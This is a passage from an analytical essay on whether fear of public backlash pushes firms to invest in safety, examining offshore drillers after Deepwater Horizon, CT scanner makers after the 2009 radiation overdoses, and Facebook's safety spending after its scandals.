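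The $20 million is more likely an average for each of the five companies than a combined figure. Markey also called it less than a tenth of 1% of profits. At $20 million each, the companies would have spent $100 million a year, almost exactly a tenth of 1% of their yearly profits of $96 billion. A combined $20 million would be only 0.02%. If the figure is per company, they spent about $130 on exploration for every dollar of safety research.

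Markey chose an unflattering comparison, since research and development spending excludes blowout preventers (the heavy valves that should seal a well in an emergency), crew training and inspections, which probably cost far more. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the companies' overall safety spending, but a better one of whether they were preparing for new dangers as they moved into deeper water. Tad Patzek, a petroleum engineer at the University of Texas, told Congress that year that the industry had eliminated most of its research capabilities.

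The companies' spill response plans were worse. Those of the major companies were "practically identical", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010). They mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico, and listed emergency contact details for experts who had died long before. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, called them "paper exercises" (Hebert, *Congress grills oil execs on spill prep*, 2010). The plans were probably this poor because federal law made them a condition of drilling, and a company writing a plan to get a permit needs only one that the regulator will accept.

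Executives also had little reason to think a very large spill was possible. Before the accident, the industry and the government used a risk model that estimated the most likely size of a large spill at BP's well as 4,600 barrels. The well released roughly a thousand times as much. Cohen and colleagues point out that firms that underestimate the cost of a disaster will spend too little on preventing it. Fear of backlash cannot correct that mistake, because executives who expect a small spill will also expect a small backlash.

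### Why nobody could close the well

Neither the companies nor the government had equipment ready to stop a deepwater well from flowing. The only proven method was to drill a second well into the first near its bottom, which would take three months or more, so BP and government scientists improvised. They lowered a dome over the leak, pumped in heavy mud, and tried to clog the blowout preventer with golf balls and pieces of rubber. A new cap finally stopped the oil on 15 July.

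The industry had seen offshore wells leak before. In 1979 the Ixtoc well in Mexican waters caused a major spill in the Gulf. In August 2009, eight months before BP's accident, the Montara well off Australia blew out and leaked for two and a half months. After the Exxon Valdez spill, oil companies promised to fund research on spill response through a joint organisation, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, but the commission found that they soon forgot these promises. The organisation bought skimmers and floating barriers, which companies needed to satisfy the 1990 act, but it had no plan for sealing a well on the seabed.

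Aldy gives one reason why no single company developed such equipment. A company that owned the only cap would come under great pressure to lend it to any competitor with a runaway well, so its competitors would not need to buy their own. Suppose, for illustration, that five equal companies together face a 1% chance each year of a $60 billion spill, and that a $1 billion containment system would halve the cost of the spill. The system would save the five companies $300 million a year, so if they shared the price, they would recover it in a little over three years. A company that bought it alone would save only $60 million a year on its own risk and take almost 17 years to recover the price. Oil companies could have solved this free-riding problem with a simple agreement to share the price.

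### The moratorium and BP's bill

On 27 May 2010 President Obama announced a six-month halt to new deepwater drilling, which suspended work on 33 exploratory wells. This was shared backlash, because the order also applied to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. According to *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses* (Hunsader, Javine and Dickens, 2012), a judge lifted the ban on 22 June, and the government issued a new one on 12 July and ended it on 12 October, but it granted no new deepwater permit until the end of February 2011. One forecast had put the losses at $2.1 billion in output and 8,000 jobs, but the actual losses were smaller because only two of the affected rigs left the Gulf and many companies used the time to service their equipment.

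BP eventually paid over $60 billion, according to The Regulatory Review (2022), an online publication on regulation. The article calls the whole sum fines, but the total must include clean-up and compensation, since BP agreed in June 2010 to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. Much of the money was therefore payment for harm, and a smaller part was due to backlash in the strict sense.

Share prices give a rough idea of how much the spill hurt BP's reputation, beyond its direct costs. By 1 June 2010 BP had lost about $57 billion in market value, or $38 billion after Cohen and colleagues allowed for a fall in the whole London market. By the end of that year, BP estimated that the spill had cost it $40.9 billion. Because the adjusted loss was smaller than this, it leaves no room for an extra penalty to BP's reputation. The choice of date matters, though. By mid-June the company's value had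 halved, from about $190 billion to $95 billion, as investors briefly feared something much worse than the cost of the spill and some analysts discussed bankruptcy.

Political pressure may also explain why the liability cap did not protect BP. In May the head of its American business told Congress that the company would pay all legitimate claims, which meant paying far more than the $75 million cap. BP might have lost the cap's protection anyway if a court had found gross negligence or a broken safety rule. Even so, the episode supports the point that a cap matters less to a rich firm when the public is angry.

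BP announced a new safety division in September 2010. Cohen and colleagues thought it impossible to tell whether the company was acting on new information about the risks, giving in to public pressure or trying to head off stricter rules. BP also spent about $500 million on improving its brand.

### What drillers changed, and who made them

The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) is the fullest account of the decade after Deepwater Horizon. It was written by a committee of experts whom the regulator and others often consult. The table groups the main changes by what prompted them.

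| Change | What prompted it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management systems, with audits by outside firms | Federal rules from 2010 onwards | Helps to prevent accidents |
| Stricter requirements for well design and blowout preventers | A federal rule of 2016 | Helps to prevent accidents |
| Two containment organisations | The companies, after the president called for one; the regulator accepts membership as evidence for a drilling permit | Limits a spill after a blowout |
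| Center for Offshore Safety | The industry, after the commission recommended a safety institute | Shares data and guidance, and accredits auditors |
| More than 250 new or updated technical standards | The API; voluntary until the regulator adopts them | Helps to prevent accidents |
| Team training for drilling crews in controlling wells | The drilling contractors' association, in 2017 | Helps to prevent accidents |
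| A shared database of incidents | The regulator pays for it; reporting is voluntary except for certain equipment failures | Reveals hazards |

The largest voluntary payment was for the containment company. In July 2010 four of the five biggest oil companies committed $1 billion to equipment that could be at work within weeks of a blowout. If each of the five did spend $20 million a year on safety research, that equals ten years of their combined research spending. But the president had proposed such a consortium in May, the White House had discussed it with oil companies in June, and the companies wanted the government to let them drill again. Aldy took part in those discussions and may overstate their influence, but the dates are consistent with his account. The equipment might stop a blowout from becoming a disaster, but it does nothing to prevent one, and at first it could not have dealt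 with an accident like Ixtoc, where the rig collapsed on top of the well.

The committee judged mandatory safety management systems to be potentially the most important reform. Regulators had wanted them for years but got them only after the disaster. The third round of audits, about ten years later, found progress but uneven commitment.

The Center for Offshore Safety is the industry's nearest equivalent to INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, which the commission had recommended as a model. The commission wanted the center to be independent of the API because the API's lobbying would damage its credibility, but the industry placed it inside the API, on the technical side. A company can drill without joining, and members account for only about 60% of production. The center's technical work seems useful, and smaller companies have joined since it cut its fees. But chief executives do not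 meet there to press one another on safety, as nuclear executives do at INPO.

The National Academies committee found "little visible evidence" that the industry was working together to improve its safety culture, though it said some companies might have done so individually without publicising it. One explanation is that the industry has many kinds of company with competing associations. Another is that companies fear lawsuits, as Canadian chemical producers and TEPCO did, and so are reluctant to share information about their mistakes. Offshore workers who report a near miss lack the kind of legal protection that airline crews have. Airline crews file about 100,000 reports a year, while direct reports from offshore workers remain rare.

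Company filings show a similar preference for low-cost changes. Heflin and Wallace compared oil and gas companies' annual reports before and after the spill and found that the companies wrote more about their disaster plans but disclosed no more about capital spending on environmental protection. A company can increase its spending without reporting it, so this is only weak evidence of how much they spent.

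The regulator loosened the rules as the disaster became more distant. In 2018 it dropped a requirement for outside experts to verify that certain safety equipment could withstand extreme conditions. In 2019 it revised the 2016 well rule, giving companies more room to request exceptions to the requirements on drilling safety margins and on monitoring wells from shore. The committee judged that the 2019 version kept the important reforms, and the regulator proposed further revisions in 2022. Voluntary commitments had also faded after the Exxon Valdez spill, but a company can abandon a promise without telling anyone, while weakening a rule requires a public procedure.

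### Accidents since 2010

The committee thought these reforms should be reducing the risk of another disaster, but that the data could not confirm it. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reprints the regulator's yearly counts for U.S. federal waters. The table gives averages for several periods and leaves out 2010.

| Yearly average | 2009 | 2011–13 | 2014–17 | 2018–21 |
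|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of well control | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fires | 144 | 119 | 92 | 91 |
| Injuries | 239 | 280 | 225 | 179 |
| Deaths | 4 | 3.3 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Spills of more than one barrel | 51 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 14.5 |

Spills fell most, starting immediately, while injuries rose for three years before they declined. A single earlier year is a poor baseline, and longer records do not match these figures. The commission counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf from 1996 to 2009, or 5.6 a year. Comparing the regulator's later figures with that average would exaggerate the improvement, because the two sources must define the event differently. For the 12 months to September 2009, the commission lists seven and the regulator's table has three.

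The amount of work also fell. Companies removed more than 1,800 old platforms in shallow water over 11 years, mostly because they no longer produced oil, which left fewer platforms where a fire could start. Losses of well control fell from nine in 2013 to four in 2021, but the rate per hour of drilling work in 2021 was almost twice that of 2013, the previous peak. Drilling hours must therefore have fallen by about three-quarters. The lower totals do not show that drilling became safer, though four events are also too few to show that it became more dangerous.

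None of these measures predicts a disaster well. No major offshore catastrophe happened anywhere for 20 years after 1989, and then two happened within eight months. BP's record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent until April 2010.

### Whether other drillers lost anything

According to the Regulatory Review article, the industry's response was modest because the spill barely hurt other companies. Its authors summarise their own research on the years 2007 to 2017, which used a method called synthetic control to compare BP with an artificial company made by combining several similar companies that had no accident. They measured reputation with YouGov surveys. BP's reputation fell, recovered over 18 months, and then settled below that of the artificial company for years. They found no effect on BP's share price after the first year, and no effect on the reputations or share prices of other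 oil companies.

Event studies find losses elsewhere, but only in parts of the industry. After allowing for movements in the stock market and the oil price, Heflin and Wallace found that shares in the 29 companies with drilling operations in American waters lost about 5.5% over the first seven or eight trading days. They ran the same test on up to 45 ordinary periods, and none gave as strong a result. For all 162 oil and gas companies together, the loss was under 2%, and roughly a quarter of the ordinary periods gave a result at least as strong, so that loss could easily have been chance.

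Hunsader and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices at the time of the explosion, probably because their test covered only two days and the Coast Guard did not confirm the leak until four days after the explosion. They did find that drilling contractors lost 2.1% and makers of drilling equipment lost 4.4% around the two announcements of the drilling ban, while refiners and exploration companies had no significant loss. Contractors working in the Gulf lost about 2%, and other contractors lost almost nothing.

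The studies conflict less than they seem to. The companies that lost money were those the government stopped from working, and surveys found no damage to their reputations because the public was angry with BP. The evidence that the spill had no effect on long-term share prices is weak. BP paid about a third of its earlier market value because of the spill, and synthetic control did not detect the loss. A method that misses a loss of that size can't rule out a 5% loss at another company. Heflin and Wallace's longer test is also too imprecise to show whether the early loss lasted. It found that the offshore companies had lost 0.9% over 71 trading days, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

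The size of the loss does not explain the weak response very well. Chemical companies set up Responsible Care when an accident at one company cost others in the same branch about 1.1% on average, much less than the offshore companies lost in April 2010. The Regulatory Review article says that oil companies launched no initiative of this kind, but it leaves out the Center for Offshore Safety and so overstates the contrast with the chemical industry. The length of the loss may matter more. Reactor operators faced years of closures and cancelled orders after Three Mile Island, but most drillers were back at work within a year.

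### Why a higher cap would barely affect small firms

Soon after the spill, members of Congress proposed raising the liability cap from $75 million to $10 billion. Supporters argued that larger damages should make companies more careful and that taxpayers should not have to pay for an oil company's mistakes. Smaller independent companies, which run a substantial part of the Gulf's offshore industry, said they could not afford the insurance. The bill stalled in the Senate and never became law.

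Cohen and colleagues argued that a higher cap would do little by itself to make those companies safer, because they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay large damages. The law never required an offshore operator to show more than $150 million in assets or insurance. Their argument is stronger still because a company must already pay for the whole clean-up, which cost Exxon $2.1 billion. A clean-up on that scale would bankrupt a firm worth $150 million before damages claims reached the old cap, so raising the cap would not increase what it stood to lose.

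Four researchers proposed setting a separate liability cap for each well, equal to the harm its worst possible spill would do, and making the operator buy insurance up to that amount. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have reason to inspect the well and charge careless operators more. This would also provide an outside check on managers, since shareholders can't easily see whether a manager is cutting corners to earn this year's bonus. An insured firm may take greater risks, so the scheme depends on premiums that rise with the danger. An article on the proposals in Resources, the magazine of the research institute where the four worked, adds that private insurers might find it hard to cover such large sums. In that case, the government could require companies to own enough assets themselves, though this would keep many small firms out of deepwater drilling.

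Some insurers said that unlimited liability would be uninsurable, but in September 2010 the reinsurer Munich Re announced a scheme that might provide $10 billion to $20 billion of cover for each drilling operation. That would have been enough for most spills, though not for BP's.

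## CT scanner makers after the radiation overdoses of 2009

After a scandal over radiation overdoses in 2009, the makers of CT scanners could make money from safety because hospitals choose their own scanners and can compare how much radiation each one uses. An oil company, by contrast, earns nothing extra at the pump for drilling safely, because drivers cannot tell whether the oil in their petrol came from a carefully drilled well.

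A CT (computed tomography) scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into cross-sections of the body. It shows much more than an ordinary X-ray, but a chest scan delivers about 350 times the radiation. Americans had more than 62 million CT scans in 2006, up from about three million in 1980, according to *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo.

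### The overdoses

In February 2008 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the settings on a scanner to give doctors a better view of blood flow in the brain. For the next 18 months the machine gave possible stroke patients eight times the normal dose, according to *Hospital error in plain sight* in the Los Angeles Times. The dose appeared on the technician's screen at every scan. About 80 of the 206 patients lost hair, but their doctors did not connect this with the scan. The hospital found the mistake only in August 2009, when one patient reported it.

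The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned other hospitals that October. A week later the New York Times began a series on medical radiation that ran to more than 20 articles over two years. Walt Bogdanich, who reported the series, said in NPR's *Reporting On Hidden Dangers Of Medical Radiation* (2011) that hospitals hurried to buy new machines without spending enough on training.

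The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) counted about 385 overdosed patients at six hospitals, all scanned on machines made by GE Healthcare or Toshiba. It found that neither company had broken any rules and that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the makers' specifications. The courts also cleared the makers.

Patients and doctors became more worried about CT scans in general. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients and 9% of emergency doctors believed the scans raised lifetime cancer risk. By 2010, 25% of patients in another survey believed this, and in 2012 almost all the doctors who answered a third survey knew of the risk. The surveys covered different groups, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large.

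### Counting patents on radiation safety

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, tested whether the scandal redirected the makers' research. They used American patents, which the patent office sorts into narrow subclasses by what each invention does. They classed eight of the 140 subclasses for diagnostic radiation equipment as radiation safety. According to *Online Appendices* (Galasso and Luo, 2020), they read the official descriptions, picked five subclasses, such as shielding and adjusting exposure to the patient's size, and added the three broader subclasses above them. The eight contained 234 patents applied for between 2005 and 2015. The other 132, with 4,328 patents on other features of the same kinds of machine, served as the comparison group.

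They then used difference-in-differences, treating 2010 onwards as the period after the scandal, to estimate the equation

patents = subclass effect + year effect + β × (1 for a safety subclass from 2010 onwards, otherwise 0)

where β is the effect of the scandal. It came out at 1.78 extra patents a year in each safety subclass. Without the scandal the average would have been 1.63, so patenting rose by about 110%. The margin of error is wide, and the result is compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 12% to about 200%. With only eight safety subclasses, even that range may be too narrow.

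Safety patents dipped slightly in 2009 and 2010, then pulled ahead by a growing margin that became statistically significant in 2013. The patent data end in 2015, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted. One indicator may have peaked in 2014. Among patents mainly about something else, the share that also listed a safety subclass was 12 percentage points higher in 2014 than in 2009, but only 6 points higher in 2015. The drop may not be real, because the patent office had not yet granted many of the 2015 applications.

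The choice of comparison group matters more. If makers moved engineers from image quality to safety, patents in the comparison group would fall, and the method would exaggerate the rise in safety patents. This is a serious possibility because 87% of the safety patents belonged to organisations that also held patents in the comparison group. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the test with more distant technologies. The table gives these results and their findings on new products and what hospitals did.

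| What they measured | Compared with | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety patents | Other features of radiation equipment | 2005–15 | +110% |
| Radiation safety patents | Diagnostic devices without radiation, or medical implants | 2005–15 | +56% to +87% |
| Radiation safety patents | Implants, leaving out firms active in both fields | 2005–15 | +36% |
| New radiation devices for diagnosis | Other medical devices of moderate risk | 2005–17 | +30% |
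| High-radiation scans of Medicare patients | Ordinary X-rays, or MRI and ultrasound | 2005–17 | about −20% |
| Purchases and major upgrades of CT scanners | Chest X-ray machines | 2008–18 | +25% |

The estimates from distant technologies are probably closer to the true increase in safety research. The figure for new products comes from the notices that makers must send the FDA before they sell a device. Nearly all of that rise came from products whose summaries mentioned "dose". A maker might have added the word to please a worried regulator, but the patents also suggest that safety research increased.

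### Warnings and low-dose images

Some of the new features were simple and took little research. Makers added warnings that appear when a dose exceeds a set level, software that records doses, and safer instructions for particular scans. These would have helped at Cedars-Sinai.

The more ambitious change was iterative reconstruction, in which the scanner's computer starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. This can produce a usable image with up to 90% less radiation. Engineers had known the method since the 1970s but had put it aside because a single slice took about 45 minutes to compute, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even the modern versions were slow at first, and their images looked artificially smooth. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them.

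GE and Siemens had products using this method under FDA review in 2010, and Toshiba and Philips followed in 2011. A year is too short to develop such a product from nothing, so GE and Siemens must have done much of the work before the scandal. An industry insider told Galasso and Luo that makers had always tried to reduce doses, but that doctors' main request had been to "see more stuff". In February 2010 the makers' association, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, claimed that innovations over the previous 20 years had cut radiation by up to 75% for many procedures (Imaging Technology News 2010). Makers had therefore invested in safety before the scandal, but had not pushed a safer method that their customers would have found slower, with images that were harder to read.

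### Why hospitals would pay for safety

In Galasso and Luo's model, a scanner is worth b − rH to a hospital, where b is the quality of its images, r its radiation risk and H the weight the hospital gives to each unit of risk. Suppose an old scanner has a quality of 60 and a risk of 60, and a new one has a quality of 50 and a risk of 20. If H is 0.2, the old scanner is worth 48 and the new one 46, so the hospital keeps the old one. If a scandal raises H to 0.5, the old scanner is worth 30 and the new one 40. The maker can then charge up to 10 for the new one, which makes it profitable to develop and sell even though the technology has not changed.

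In this model, fear does not always increase total research. If existing machines are already about as safe as science allows, makers have little to offer frightened customers, so fear mostly reduces sales.

The behaviour of American hospitals fits the model, because they scanned less but replaced their scanners more often. If they had simply lost faith in CT, they would have bought fewer machines. Upgrades rose most at the six hospitals in the FDA's investigation. Fear may explain only part of the fall in scanning, since Lee and Levy, whom Galasso and Luo cite, attributed the slowdown in medical imaging to a combination of policies.

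Some buyers also asked for safety directly. Cedars-Sinai's chief executive wrote to the FDA to suggest dose displays, alerts and password protection. An imaging centre in Minnesota advertised its low-dose scanner, and its chief of radiology called the technology "a real selling point".

### What regulators and Congress added

This case separates public fear from other pressures better than the earlier ones do. Hospitals made the mistake, so the makers had no defective product to recall and no damages to pay. Liability law did not change. GE's share price fell but those of the other leading makers did not, so investors seem to have expected little backlash against the industry as a whole. VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies*, another summary by Galasso and Luo, describes innovation as rising even without changes in liability or regulation.

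That is right about liability but oversimplifies regulation. From late 2009 the FDA took longer to approve radiation devices. In February 2010 it announced that it might require dose displays and alarms, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's client note *FDA’s Radiation Exposure Concerns Prompt Development of New Requirements*. A House subcommittee called a hearing for 26 February, and the day before the hearing MITA announced that makers would begin installing dose warnings that year.

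MITA's director told MDedge, a medical news site, that the timing of the announcement had nothing to do with the FDA or the hearing. AuntMinnie's *MITA unveils radiation dose warning system for CT scanners* called it a bid to "get ahead of the radiation dose issue", which is more plausible. But some makers had already installed the warnings, so politics probably affected the timing more than the decision to add them. The industry also tried to deflect criticism. The Holmes Report, a trade publication on public relations, says the firm Powell Tate found a patient to tell the hearing how advances in imaging had kept her alive.

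The politicians were more interested in the people who ran the machines than in the companies that made them. One witness said that some states regulated hairdressers more closely than people who gave medical radiation (American Institute of Physics, *House Hearing Highlights the Need for Federal Medical Radiation Standards*, 2010). A bill to certify operators had 134 sponsors but never became law.

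The makers also did much more than regulators asked. In its *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010), FDA requested clearer instructions and a warning before any scan likely to injure the skin or cause hair loss, but not iterative reconstruction. Fear of regulation can therefore explain the dose warnings, but it is a poor explanation for the costlier work on low-dose images.

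In 2014, Congress told Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to pay less for scans on machines without standard dose features. The cuts began in 2016 and reached 15% in 2017, according to CMS's *Computed Tomography Modifier Reduction List*. The law came too late to start the rise in patents, but it may have contributed to the later upgrades. The makers' association, which had developed the standard, thanked the government for putting the cuts into effect on time (MITA 2016). Its support is unsurprising, since the cuts gave hospitals a reason to replace old scanners.

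In December 2009, two studies raised a separate fear, about the radiation from ordinary CT scans. One estimated that a year's scans in the United States would cause as many as 29,000 cancers. Makers may have been responding to buyers worried by either the overdoses or the studies, but the estimate of 110% cannot be the effect of the overdoses alone.

### What patents do not measure

Galasso and Luo counted inventions and products, but these counts don't measure what makers spent or how much radiation patients received. A patented invention may never reach a hospital, and a hospital can misconfigure a good scanner, as Cedars-Sinai did. AuntMinnieEurope's *CT dose survey raises new patient safety concerns* reports that the share of scans delivering a very high dose rose from 0.25% to 0.86% between 2017 and 2022, after the introduction of new scanners. Fortune (2025) reported a study estimating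 that CT scans could eventually account for 5% of new cancers in the United States if use and doses stayed the same.

Buyers also did not respond in proportion to the harm. A radiation scientist at Columbia University told the Los Angeles Times that each overdose at Cedars-Sinai carried a 1-in-600 risk of a brain tumour, which implies about a third of one expected tumour among all 206 patients. The estimate of 29,000 cancers came from scans that mostly went as planned, and for years these had caused no scandal.

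The study also does not show that makers feared a scandal enough to prevent one, since the surge in safety patents followed the overdoses. Siemens and Philips had no part in the accidents, so for them the surge counts as safety spending before an incident, and Siemens' estimated increase in safety patents was about twice GE's. But both had a new product to sell, which was reason enough to invest in safety even without any fear of public anger.

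### Buyers and politicians

Buyers who want safety pay the firm that supplies it, so competitors have a reason to move first. A backlash shared by the whole industry doesn't reward the first firm to act. Hospitals could also see the dose on a screen, whereas people living near a chemical plant cannot see the chance of an explosion. TEPCO would have seen a safety upgrade as an admission of a problem, but scanner makers could advertise one as a new model.

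When no buyer will pay for safety, fear can drive firms out of a market, as it did with medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont stopped selling to all makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that implant patents fell about 35% below the level implied by the trend in other medical devices, but found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents. Implants earned DuPont too little to justify the risk, and leaving was cheaper than finding out which customers made safe products. These firms feared lawsuits rather than politicians, but backlash also threatens a loss without offering extra sales, and a firm can avoid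 it by leaving a market.

Lawsuits against the makers had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. For an average of seven years, a firm under mass litigation was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the affected category. Its patenting did not slow, and the devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. The paper suggests that one reason for the delay, which TEPCO's managers would have recognised, is that lawyers warn firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit because the new design may help to prove that the old one was defective.

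## Social media companies after their scandals

Facebook's users pay nothing and its customers are advertisers, so making the service safer earns the company little unless users or advertisers would otherwise leave. A scanner maker, by contrast, can charge hospitals more for a safer machine. The harm from social media also builds up more slowly than the harm from a chemical leak, over billions of posts, and the public tends to learn of it years later from a leaked document or a trial. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is still useful to study because it kept publishing figures for its safety work through repeated scandals.

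### The promises of 2017 and 2018

In autumn 2017 Facebook told Congress that posts by a Russian influence operation might have reached 126 million Americans around the 2016 presidential election. Senators had just proposed disclosure rules for online political advertising. On 1 November, as Facebook's general counsel finished two days of testimony, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about 10,000 people already worked on safety and security and that the company planned to double that number within a year (*META Q3 2017 Earnings Call*, 2017). He warned that the cost would significantly reduce profits.

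Facebook had made smaller promises earlier that year, each within weeks of an embarrassment. It said it would hire 3,000 more people to review posts after users broadcast killings live on the site, and 1,000 more to review advertisements after it found that Russians had bought some.

The next scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, held data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz that also took information about quiz takers' friends. Facebook later put the number affected at up to 87 million. It had known about the problem since December 2015, when the Guardian reported an earlier version of the story. Facebook then told the consultancy to delete the data and accepted its assurances that it had done so, but did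 not tell the users. Notifying them would have cost very little, but it would have been an admission. TEPCO's managers had feared that a higher sea wall would be an admission too.

By the end of 2018 Facebook reported more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, roughly triple the number a little over a year earlier. No American law required this. It is good evidence that a company that fears backlash will spend money on safety, though Facebook was responding to its own scandals and could easily afford to.

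### What the figures count

| When | What the company reported | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | About 10,000 people, to double within a year | Hearings on Russian interference |
| End of 2018 | More than 30,000 people | Aftermath of Cambridge Analytica |
| September 2021 | 40,000 people; more than $13 billion since 2016 | Newspaper stories based on leaked documents |
| 2024 | About 40,000 people; more than $20 billion since 2016 | Lawsuits and hearings on child safety |
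| October 2024 | 40,000 people; more than $50 billion since 2016 | Questions from Canadian members of parliament |

The 40,000 safety workers are not mainly Facebook employees. In late 2017 the whole company had 23,165 staff, and some of the first 10,000 safety workers were contractors, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. The 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. About 15,000 people reviewed posts. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Facebook paid one contractor, Accenture, about $500 million a year for this work.

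Reviewers are necessary, but most of them deal with posts that are already online. They don't control how the service recommends posts or how easily a stranger can message a child, and a company could prevent harm through those choices. Facebook responded to this criticism in *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), saying that it now placed safety teams inside product development to deal with problems before launch. It did not say how many of its 40,000 safety and security workers were on those teams.

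The starting point is also unclear. Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021) reports that the company compared its 40,000 safety and security workers with 10,000 five years earlier, which would be 2016. But Zuckerberg gave the same figure of 10,000 for November 2017, after a year of hiring reviewers. The published totals do not cover the years before 2016.

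If the $13 billion covers the start of 2017 to the middle of 2021, it is about 4% of revenue for that period. In 2021 alone the company spent about $45 billion buying back its own shares. The later totals are harder to believe. Meta's web page *Preventing Election Interference* gave a total of more than $20 billion. Then in October 2024 the company's head of public policy in Canada told members of parliament it was more than $50 billion, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2024). Meta cannot have spent another $30 billion in a few months, so one of the figures is wrong or counts something different. No outsider has audited any of them.

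Facebook's spending on safety made its platform somewhat safer. The company had removed more than 150 covert influence operations by September 2021. It estimated that hate speech made up about 5 of every 10,000 views of posts on Facebook that year, half the rate nine months earlier.

### What the scandals cost Facebook

On 26 July 2018 Facebook's shares fell by almost 19%, a loss of nearly $120 billion and probably the largest any company had suffered in one day until then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's stock tanks on lower earnings and guidance* (2018), an article on a technology news site. Much of the fall was due to weak growth rather than backlash. Revenue and user growth had fallen short of forecasts, and growth was going to slow further, partly because users were moving to formats that carried fewer advertisements. The Daily Star's *Facebook's grim forecast* also lists a new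 European privacy law and the privacy scandals as causes. The finance chief said operating profit would fall from 44% of revenue to the mid-30s for more than two years.

Part of that forecast was the cost of safety itself. Investors were therefore punishing the company for promising to prevent harm as well as for the harm, which could have taught other executives to promise less. Safety spending also never hurt profits as much as Zuckerberg had forecast. Operating profit was 34% of revenue in 2019 (about 41% without a fine), 38% in 2020 and 40% in 2021.

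After Cambridge Analytica, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 agreement on privacy. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion fine, then by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere, and to accept new oversight of its handling of data. The fine was less than three months of Facebook's 2018 profit, and its shares rose when the deal leaked.

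Shareholders then sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors, seeking about $8 billion to repay the company for the fine and related costs. The case went to trial in Delaware in July 2025 and settled on the second day for $190 million. Directors can therefore face a personal claim over a scandal, but this one took seven years and recovered about 2% of the amount sought.

Advertisers had even less effect. More than 1,000 of them joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook's revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Most of its income comes from millions of small businesses that could not afford to leave.

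### Proposals that executives turned down

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of the company's internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the financial regulator. The best known was a 2019 slide reporting that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for most other problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair objection to the slide, but some girls did report that Instagram made them feel worse.

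The Journal's first stories appeared in mid-September, and Facebook published its $13 billion total about a week later. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October. That day Arturo Béjar, a consultant who had once run an engineering team at Facebook, wrote to Zuckerberg about a company survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Béjar later told Congress that Zuckerberg never replied.

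Haugen's papers mostly showed what the company knew. Lawsuits over harm to children, many of them filed by state attorneys general in 2023, also revealed proposals its staff had made. The table lists three of these proposals as the plaintiffs' filings describe them.

| Proposal | Expected cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research and reduce loneliness and compulsive use (April 2019) | 24 engineers, researchers and other staff | Managers cited a lack of staff; the head of Instagram declined to pay for it |
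| Permanently ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery (2019–20) | Loss of popular filters | Zuckerberg overruled it, saying that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm |
| Make all teenagers' accounts private by default (2019–20) | About 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Applied to new users under 16 in 2021 and to all teenagers in 2024 |

When David Ginsberg, a vice president, made the 2019 request, he told Zuckerberg that the company faced scrutiny over addiction and teenagers. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, the head of policy, also asked for more staff for this work and warned of the growing risk of regulation and criticism. Both men anticipated a backlash and cited it to the chief executive in writing as a reason to spend, but they did not get what they asked for.

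If each of Ginsberg's 24 people had cost $500,000 a year, the team would have cost $12 million a year. In 2026 Meta recorded a charge of about $10 billion to settle with the states. A year of the team's work would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of such a settlement by about one-eighth of a percentage point. The real obstacle was probably lost advertising revenue, not salaries. If the team had succeeded in reducing compulsive use, people would also have spent less time looking at advertisements, and that would have cost Meta far more than the team did.

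Short time horizons do not explain the refusals well either. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, has run the company since he founded it, and could expect to still be running it when any backlash came. Meta was also rich enough to pay any plausible damages. If fear of backlash makes firms invest in safety, it should have done so at Meta, which was close to the ideal case.

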